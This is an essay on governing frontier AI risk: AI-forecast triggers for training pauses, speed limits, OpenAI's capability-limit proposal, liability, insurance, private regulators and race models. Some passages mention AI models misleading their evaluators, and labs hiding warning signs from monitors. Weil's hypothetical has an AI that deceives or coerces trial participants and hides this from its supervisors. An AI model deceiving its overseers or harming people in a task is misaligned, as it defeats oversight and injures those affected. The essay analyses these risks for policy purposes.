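AI can update the forecasts whenever a lab changes its plans, which would be far too much work for a human panel. Using AI also avoids the need to attract traders to hundreds of separate contracts. Abaluck wants superforecasters to contribute less frequent forecasts until AI forecasts as well as they do. The evaluators could also consider prediction-market prices, including those from markets inside the labs, where employees would have to trade with money the company gave them.

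The last step uses the forecast risk of resuming training because stopping training should itself lower the current risk. A rule based on the current risk might therefore end the pause immediately and then start it again. But if nobody makes progress on safety during the pause, the forecast risk of resuming is unlikely to fall, and the pause could go on indefinitely.

A pause in development also leaves existing models in use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms whose risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced AI exceeds a safe level that rises steadily over time. If development stops, the gap shrinks, but existing AI remains dangerous until the gap closes. A regulator might therefore also need to restrict the use of existing models. Abaluck's proposal allows for this by requiring authorisation for both training runs and deployments above certain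 levels of forecast risk.

Taking the highest risk as the headline figure can also understate the danger. If a lab's work carries five independent risks of 2% each, the highest is 2%, but the chance that at least one disaster happens is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%.

### A precise question, and the tests before it counts

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. His GPT-7 question concerns a biological incident that kills at least one million people, anywhere in the world, by 1 June 2029. Access to GPT-7 must have been necessary for the incident or have contributed substantially to it. OpenAI must also have released the model to the public through its API before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Such safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers with high-risk biology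 questions, and giving different customers different levels of access.

Even this question is ambiguous. The safeguards are only examples, so it isn't clear how the question would apply if OpenAI adopted two of the three. Somebody would also have to judge whether GPT-7 contributed substantially to an attack whose perpetrators might be dead or unknown. A betting exchange has to settle such points after the event, but a regulator using the forecast as a trigger has to do so beforehand, because a lab facing a costly pause would contest every ambiguity.

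A bigger difficulty is that disasters on this scale are too rare to test a forecaster. Suppose the evaluators put the chance of a disaster at 1% in each of 100 separate cases, and no disaster follows. If they were right, that would happen about 37% of the time. If the true risk were 2%, twice what they said, it would still happen 13% of the time. Abaluck therefore wants to validate the evaluators on events that happen more often, and asks:

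- whether AI with inside information can beat public forecasts of things like release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and changes in company valuations after a release
- whether it can predict developments that might precede a catastrophe, such as biosecurity failures short of disaster, AI that builds better AI, and success at persuading people to do something costly
- whether, on both kinds of question, it can outperform superforecasters and prediction markets

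For AI that builds AI, he suggests extending an existing test. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model the code for training a small neural network and asked it to make the training faster. The model sped up the training by a factor of about 52, compared with 4 for a skilled human. Evaluators could try to predict how much future models will speed up the training of larger networks.

Passing these tests would show that the evaluators had useful inside knowledge and were calibrated on ordinary events. It would be weaker evidence that they could estimate the risk of a one-in-a-thousand disaster, because a forecaster can predict release dates well and still misjudge the probability of a rare catastrophe by a factor of ten.

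### False alarms and the threshold

Suppose 1 in 100 reviewed models is dangerous, and the trigger fires on 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Among 10,000 models, it would fire on 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 585 times it fires, or about 15%, would the model be dangerous.

Whether that is good enough depends on the ratio of the pause's cost to the harm it prevents. If a pause costs 10 units and prevents a harm of 100, the threshold is again 10%, so pausing on every alarm makes sense even though 85% of alarms are false. If the harm is only 50, the threshold is 20% and the same alarms don't justify a pause. The table shows the total cost of 10,000 reviews under different policies. In the last row, an audit costs 1 unit and always reveals whether the model is dangerous.

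| Policy | Cost if the harm is 100 | Cost if the harm is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Always pause | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pause after every alarm | 6,850 | 6,350 |
| Audit after every alarm, pause only dangerous models | 2,485 | 1,985 |

Real audits would make mistakes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an alarm should normally lead to a quick investigation before any long pause. The exception is a danger that could materialise before the audit ends.

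The threshold also depends on how much of the harm a pause would prevent. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles, to 20% in the first case. Estimating that share requires a causal forecast, which the dashboard doesn't provide. A response with smaller downsides lowers the threshold. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests setting thresholds for automated AI research in advance and, if a company crosses one, giving it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. If the downsides of that came to 2 units and it worked as well as a pause, it would be worth doing at a 2% risk.

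A regulator should judge a change in the threshold by the alarms it adds, since the average over all alarms can make a bad change look tolerable. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 95% of dangerous models but fire on 10% of safe ones. It would add five true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 1% of the added alarms would be true. Pausing for all the added alarms would cost 5,000 units and prevent 500 units of harm.

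Frequent updates make false alarms more common. If the system reviewed a safe lab every week, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 93%. In practice, errors would tend to persist from week to week, which would lower this figure. Requiring the risk to stay above the threshold for some time would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

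Requiring two evaluators to agree would also help, but only if they make different mistakes. If both had the accuracy assumed above and their errors were independent, about 77% of their joint alarms would be correct, but they would miss 19 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 10. If they shared all their mistakes, the second evaluator would add nothing. Evaluators built on frontier models have probably learned from much of the same text, so the benefit is likely somewhere in between.

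For the worst disasters, even a very low probability might justify a pause. Abaluck says that a modest risk of extinction could be enough, and that a risk above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action. He leaves the choice of threshold to further analysis.

### Limits on speed

Abaluck presents his forecasts as a basis for setting speed limits on AI, an idea he takes from *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026). The paper's model has one firm and one regulator. A technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. At each date the firm chooses how far to scale up the technology, and it can't reverse this later. Scaling up provides information about the technology, and so does waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator, but their payoffs differ. When society's payoff is *v*,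 the firm's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex and *g*(0) = 0. The firm therefore bears too little of the harm, or captures too much of the gain, and so takes risks that aren't worthwhile for society.

For example, suppose full deployment is worth 10 a year to society if the technology is good and −100 if it is bad, and there is a 5% chance that it is bad. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 a year, or 9 over two years. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is good, society could then deploy it only if it is, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Waiting is slightly better, even though deploying now is better than never deploying. A firm that receives the full benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm expects 17 from deploying now and 9.5 from waiting, so it won't wait.

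An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The firm pays no tax or penalty below the cap and may not go above it. In the example, the cap is zero in the first year, and the regulator lifts it in the second if the news is good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other system of taxes or limits guarantees society a better result, whatever the firm may privately learn and however distorted its preferences are in the way described. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself, and the cap achieves this. If the firm knows more, it might go slower than the cap allows. Since the firm is less cautious than society, anything that persuades it to slow down would also persuade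 society, so its private information can only help.

They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only policy that both has that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway through. The second property is useful in politics, where today's officials can't bind their successors. If safety research can make a bad technology good over time, waiting becomes more valuable, but a suitably adjusted speed limit is still the best policy.

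The theorems support the form of Abaluck's rule more than any particular number. They assume that the regulator knows what good and bad outcomes are worth and makes the best use of its evidence. A regulator with badly biased forecasts would set the cap at the wrong level. The model also leaves out rival firms and countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that democratic debate should address where to set the limits, who should decide them and how to enforce them.

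*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, does suggest a number. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates at, for example, 1% a month. The group's example starts with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The group assumes this would take 18 months. Regulation might reduce the risk to about 40% without letting China overtake the US. Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk is about 0.95% per company per month. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company less than 0.6% a month.

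The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A cap that strict would probably stop frontier development if the group is even roughly right about the risk.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's assumptions to show that a cap on risk can also conflict with a limit on delay. Without protection, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would carry a monthly risk 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. That would take about 17 months even if the lab put all its computing power into safety. The regulator has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can satisfy both limits. At a somewhat higher productivity,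 one policy that satisfies both reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures depend on judgments about how productive safety research is, because nobody has measured how much it reduces risk.

### OpenAI's proposal and the trouble with perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's reason is that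 models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The proposal is an if-then commitment based on general capability rather than a specific dangerous skill. OpenAI wants it to apply to the whole industry because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports.

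OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 8, on (geometric) average, has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, so a lab can estimate before a training run whether the new model will cross a limit. That makes perplexity more convenient for a rule than a test of weapons advice, where performance could jump unexpectedly.

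A limit on perplexity could also push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A lab could train a model this way to write software or carry out long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The model would become more capable while its perplexity stayed within the limit.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki considers perplexity figures hard to compare between labs and recognises that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit would therefore have to rely heavily on the "other evaluations". However, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that a benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so a small rise in the score could accompany a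 huge increase in what the model can do. A limit needs a scale that shows how much more dangerous one model is than another, and neither perplexity nor the benchmarks clearly provide one.

### Secrets, thresholds and evasion

Any rule based on inside information has to protect trade secrets. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recounts that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about their safety work, except where openness would "divulge sensitive commercial information" to a disproportionate degree. Abaluck's evaluators would see far more than the public does. If one of them were a Claude model with access to OpenAI's code, Anthropic might learn how to copy it. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in secure facilities with no outgoing network connection, and release only the probabilities and a sealed explanation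 for regulators.

This seems workable, but secrecy creates other problems. Rivals could infer from a sudden rise in a lab's forecast risk that a training run had gone unusually well, so regulators might have to keep the dashboard private. The lab would want to see the sealed explanation to contest a pause, and the public would have to trust a decision whose reasons it couldn't read. OpenAI's proposal requires much less disclosure, but its published perplexity figures come from internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify them.

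Nobody has settled who should choose the threshold. Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, and that the decision belongs to democratic processes. The company's November proposal leaves open what role governments would play and how anyone would enforce the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

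If government makes the decision, the AI Futures Project warns, officials could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company they dislike, and companies would press assessors for low numbers. Its simpler alternatives are harder to abuse. For example, regulators could require every frontier company to use at least 70% of its computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. To enforce this, regulators would need to know how each company uses its chips, whereas to enforce a cap on risk they would need to know the risk itself. But a fixed share slows a careful company as much as a reckless one.

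A lab that wants to avoid a pause could withhold its most worrying results from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes regular audits to check that the records are complete, backed by large fines, loss of the right to train or deploy frontier models, and criminal charges for deliberate concealment. Models might also mislead their evaluators.

Labs could also comply with the rule without making their models safer, for instance by removing whatever evaluators tend to treat as a warning sign. Suppose this reduced the share of dangerous models that the trigger catches from 90% to 50%, while it still fired on 5% of safe ones. Only 9% of alarms would then be true, which is below the 10% threshold in the earlier example. Pausing after every alarm would lead to losses of 10,450 units per 10,000 reviews, compared with 10,000 from never pausing. Keeping labs from knowing which evaluators are in use, as Abaluck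 suggests, would make such tuning harder. Regulators would also need to keep testing the trigger on cases where they already knew the answer, because a fall in the number of alarms could mean either that labs had become safer or that they had learned to hide the warning signs.

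## The case for changing developers' incentives

A lab has a reason to hide warning signs when a pause would cost it money and a disaster would mostly hurt other people. If it had to pay for the harm, it would want to find those signs itself. Unless labs' incentives change, better forecasts may do little. In the earlier example, a company that bore only a fifth of the harm released its model regardless of the forecast.

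*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI. Economists' usual remedy is to tax an activity that harms others. A tax suits carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from an extra tonne and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil, a law professor, argues that with AI, nobody can say how much risk a given training run adds, but when a system causes harm, a court can often trace it to the companies that built and deployed it. He would therefore rely mainly on liability.

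### Liability and bankruptcy

Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that the developer took less than reasonable care. In practice, courts compare a company's behaviour with its industry's usual practice, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). A developer that copies its rivals may therefore pay nothing, even if all of them do too little. Under strict liability, which Weil favours, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for precautions that nobody uses yet.

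Neither rule works well if the company can't pay the damages. Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Weil points out in Noema that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

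Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid a bill of that size in mid-2025. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on their investors. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, which is already out of date. The Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. Its shares might collapse after a disaster, but a company of that size has good reason to worry about a $100 billion judgment. It could still be judgment-proof against harm in the trillions.

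Trout concludes that bankruptcy isn't the main problem. If OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, their chief executives would probably behave much as they do now, because they believe they are in a race to decide humanity's future. Competition encourages labs to fix faults that annoy customers, such as made-up facts, but it gives them little reason to research rare catastrophes, because that research wins few customers and rivals can use the results for free.

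Legislators have so far avoided using liability in this way. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies liable for some harms (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The law he signed a year later, SB 53, focuses on reporting risks and caps financial penalties at $1 million, which is too little to persuade a company to buy a $50 million safeguard.

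### Premiums as forecasts

Insurance makes a developer pay for the risk of a disaster in advance, through a premium it owes every year even if nothing goes wrong. The insurer has a reason to estimate that risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if its estimate is too low and may lose customers if it is too high. A premium is therefore a forecast backed by money, like a market price, except that the insurer can inspect the company before setting it.

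Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge a frontier developer about 6 to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of coverage. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40 to 60% of their premiums in claims. Expected claims of half the premium, or $12 million, would be equivalent to a 4% yearly chance of a loss that used up the whole policy. The insurer's actual estimate is probably lower, because insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand. The premium also doesn't reflect losses above the limit, since the insurer would pay $300 million whether a disaster cost $300 million or $300 billion.

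Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer will pay. Insurers try to prevent this by leaving the company with part of each loss, inspecting its work and refusing cover unless it takes certain precautions. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, points out that insurance also depends on liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it.

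### The nuclear precedent

In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 clarified who was liable, required operators to buy insurance and promised government money for losses beyond that coverage. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, whose nuclear engineers inspect the reactors it covers. The pool adds a surcharge to the premium based on what they find. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes the same model for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, and would have to insure against them.

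A 1981 study calculated from the pool's premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure means an accident every four years, and the government report's means one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

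This is encouraging, but it is a single case with very few accidents. The pool also had little competition and could overcharge, so its pessimism may have come partly from caution rather than insight.

Insurers have done less well with dangers they didn't foresee. Life insurers plan for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before 11 September 2001, standard commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks that day cost insurers $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of a given amount of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout adds that governments and markets didn't foresee these events either.

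Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) base their doubts in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* on insurance against cyberattacks. They expect insurers to find it very hard to compare the risks of different AI companies' technology. The overall price of cyber insurance has been about right. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, US insurers paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums. But an insurer can get the overall price right without knowing which of its customers are careful.

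Trout replies that insurers can still charge according to a company's size and the sectors it sells to, which would discourage labs from deploying too much too fast. They can also insist on basic precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require multi-factor authentication. This benefit is more modest than the nuclear pool's, because if premiums depend mostly on size, a careful lab pays about as much as a reckless one of the same size.

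### How insurers treat AI now

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that in 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to do so. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed in 49 states by mid-2026. An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it, and most existing policies don't mention AI.

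These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. Developers cannot buy enough cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover, and CSIS notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of the AI insurer Testudo says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million. Anthropic warned investors before its stock market debut that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

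Insurers worry most about losses that happen at the same time. An insurer of 10,000 houses in different towns can predict roughly how many will burn down in a year. But if it covers 10,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, it may have no claims for years and then 10,000 at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not thousands of claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

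An insurer's refusal to cover AI provides much less information than a premium would. The refusal shows that the insurer can't price the risk with confidence, but the risk could still be low. It doesn't restrain developers much either, because they can operate without cover. CSIS expects the main effect to be on developers' customers, many of whom won't use a technology they can't insure.

Even a small insurance policy can be useful if the insurer tests the model before selling the policy, because the test is an informal audit. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested using executives' insurance to enforce a voluntary industry agreement on controls. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. That would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but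 also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

### Compulsory cover

If developers had to carry insurance, they would need an insurer willing to take on catastrophic risks. Trout would require the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion of cover, for named catastrophes only. Insurers could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure, which existing policies almost always exclude. Large companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary, but Trout would forbid this because the subsidiary has the same incentives as its parent.

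Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a pool if they didn't. In a mutual, developers would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to watch the rest. They would also have a reason to fund safety research together, since all of them would gain from fewer claims.

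The $2 billion minimum could still be too low. In the earlier example, halving a 1% risk would reduce expected claims on a $2 billion policy by $10 million, so the insurer wouldn't gain by insisting on the $50 million safeguard. The policy would have to cover about $10 billion before lower premiums could pay for the safeguard. Even then, the insurer would have to recognise that the safeguard worked, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would.

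Weil would require more insurance cover as models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or investors to put up enough money instead. The insurer's forecast would then help determine whether the developer could release the model.

### Damages for near misses

No insurer can cover a disaster that bankrupts the insurance industry or kills everyone. Weil proposes charging developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

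The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so the court awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages.

This makes the developer count the full risk only if it expects a near miss to occur and reach court. If one in ten such deployments led to a case, the developer's expected punitive payment would be $200 million. Making up for the other nine would take a $20 billion award, which would bankrupt many developers. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if such near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are.

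US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the ordinary damages. Here the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that courts' estimates of catastrophic risk would be erratic, so developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on precautions.

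Weil replies that any policy for reducing risk depends on some estimate of its size. A jury would make that estimate after a system had failed, with more evidence than a regulator would have had beforehand. This is a fair point, but the award would still be very sensitive to a number nobody can check. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

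### Government as insurer

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for every large training run, before anything goes wrong. The fee would depend on the probability and cost of various disasters. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own.

Since most of these disasters will never happen, the survey would score answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say the risk is above 1%, but respondents predicted, on average, that 20% would. That answer earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If the percentages were reversed, it would lose the same amount. Respondents can expect to score higher by answering honestly if most others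 do too, because someone who sincerely holds a view has reason to think it is more common than other people will predict.

Developers would still want low fees, so Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without using its own answers. But a developer could then exaggerate its rivals' risks, so most respondents would have to be independent experts.

The fees would help pay for safety research under a matching formula. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million, but if one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several labs want, as long as they don't secretly agree to fund one another's projects.

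CSIS instead proposes that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on the nuclear law, under which the government would cover losses too large for private insurers. Weil objects that this law limits what operators owe and leaves the public with the largest losses. He thinks governments know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear as much of the risk as possible. A fee that rose with the risk would partly meet his objection, but the nuclear fee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower it by running the plant more carefully.

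### Licensed private regulators

An insurer supervises its customers only as far as this saves it money. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more direct form of private supervision in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private firms to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms and obey its rules.

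For example, a government might require that skilled testers succeed in getting usable advice on making a pathogen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts. One private regulator might check training data to meet this target, and another might monitor conversations. Developers would prefer whichever cost them less, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper methods. A regulator could lose its licence if its clients missed the target. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and public agencies lack the specialised knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that a market could supply it.

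The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created mortgage securities paid them to rate those securities. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would keep checking the private regulators and could withdraw their licences.

The government can judge a private regulator by counting failures only if they are common enough. Disasters are too rare to show whether the regulator is strict, just as they are too rare to test Abaluck's AI forecasters. The government would have to judge it on more frequent events, such as failed security tests, or give it deliberately flawed systems to see whether it notices the flaws. An insurer has a stronger reason to be strict because it would have to help pay for a disaster.

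Private standards have worked well in some industries. CSIS recounts that fire insurers founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that state and local governments still turn its model codes into law. Trout gives the example of insurers pressing the government to require airbags. These insurers could learn from frequent fires or car crashes, but insurers would have no such experience of AI catastrophes until it was too late.

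Some recent bills would offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for private oversight. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have weakened the incentives Weil wants to strengthen, because a developer that knew of a danger its certifier had missed would have had less reason to fix it.

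CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations mainly to help insurers, who can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. If trustworthy verifiers checked both, insurers could charge careful companies lower premiums. This is probably the best available answer to Schwarcz and Wolff, though it depends on verifiers knowing which safeguards reduce the risk.

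Illinois passed a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first such law in any US state. The audits begin in 2028, so nobody yet knows whether they will change what developers do. An auditor has less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, who could write rules as well as check compliance.

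### Rewards and penalties in a race

Courts can't make developers pay for every kind of harm. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, and Chinese labs learn enough from it to approach the frontier. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care and releases a system that causes harm. No court would hold Meta responsible for the pressure on OpenAI.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models this pressure as a game between two developers. They race over an average of *W* rounds towards a breakthrough worth *B*. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost *c* and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, *s*. The two also share a smaller amount, *b*, from their products each round, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins *B*, and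 they split it if they tie. A developer that ignores safety throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

The paper's simulations use *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. With *s* = 1.5 and a 50% risk of disaster, the developer in each row of this table earns the following amount per round, on average:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
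| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 76.2 | 38.5 |

An unsafe developer facing a safe rival takes two-thirds as long to finish, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it instead of 100. It also earns 2.4 per round from products, but the risk of disaster halves the total from 152.4 to 76.2. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, but each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does.

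Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. When the prize is large, developers are better off as a group being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safety spreads by itself only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, developers end up unsafe even though all would be better off if everyone were safe. Outside that range, no intervention is needed in the model. Starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it doesn't help here.

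Safe developers can penalise an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but they also slow themselves down. If both sides lose the same amount of speed, and that amount is at least *s*, neither can finish, and safety wins throughout the risk range from 33% to 78%. Smaller penalties work in part of that range. If each side loses 1.125 in speed, developers who punish can displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds about 56%.

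Developers can also reward a safe rival by helping it go faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. The upper threshold then becomes 1 − (1 + *gain* − *loss*)/(3*s*), where *gain* is the speed the rival gains and *loss* is the speed the helper loses. If the rival gains 3 and the helper loses 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. A reward doesn't move the threshold if the gain equals the loss, whereas a penalty can work even when it hurts both sides equally. Developers that give rewards remain rare, because a safe developer does better by accepting help and giving none, but they make it easier for safe behaviour to spread.

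At most risk levels from 33% to 78%, penalties worked at least as well as rewards. Rewards did better when they were costly but added much more speed than they cost. Rewards also did no damage at low risk, where very efficient penalties stopped developers from taking risks that benefited the group. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how high the risk is, and that penalties may be more effective when it is clearly high. To follow this advice, policymakers would need a forecast that could distinguish a 20% risk from a 50% one.

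An institution could also reward developers first and punish them later. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, describes earlier research in which an institution rewards cooperation until enough participants cooperate, then punishes those who don't. This policy worked better than rewards or punishment alone, but the research studied general cooperation games with no race or risk of disaster.

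### From the model to real firms

The race model includes the harm a disaster does to the developer that causes it, but not the harm to anyone else. This omission matters most when the risk is low. With a 20% chance of disaster, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each per round, compared with 51 if both are safe, so haste is the better outcome in the model. But if each disaster also did the public harm equivalent to more than 53 per round, society would be better off with two safe developers. The penalties that Han and colleagues call over-regulation might then be worthwhile.

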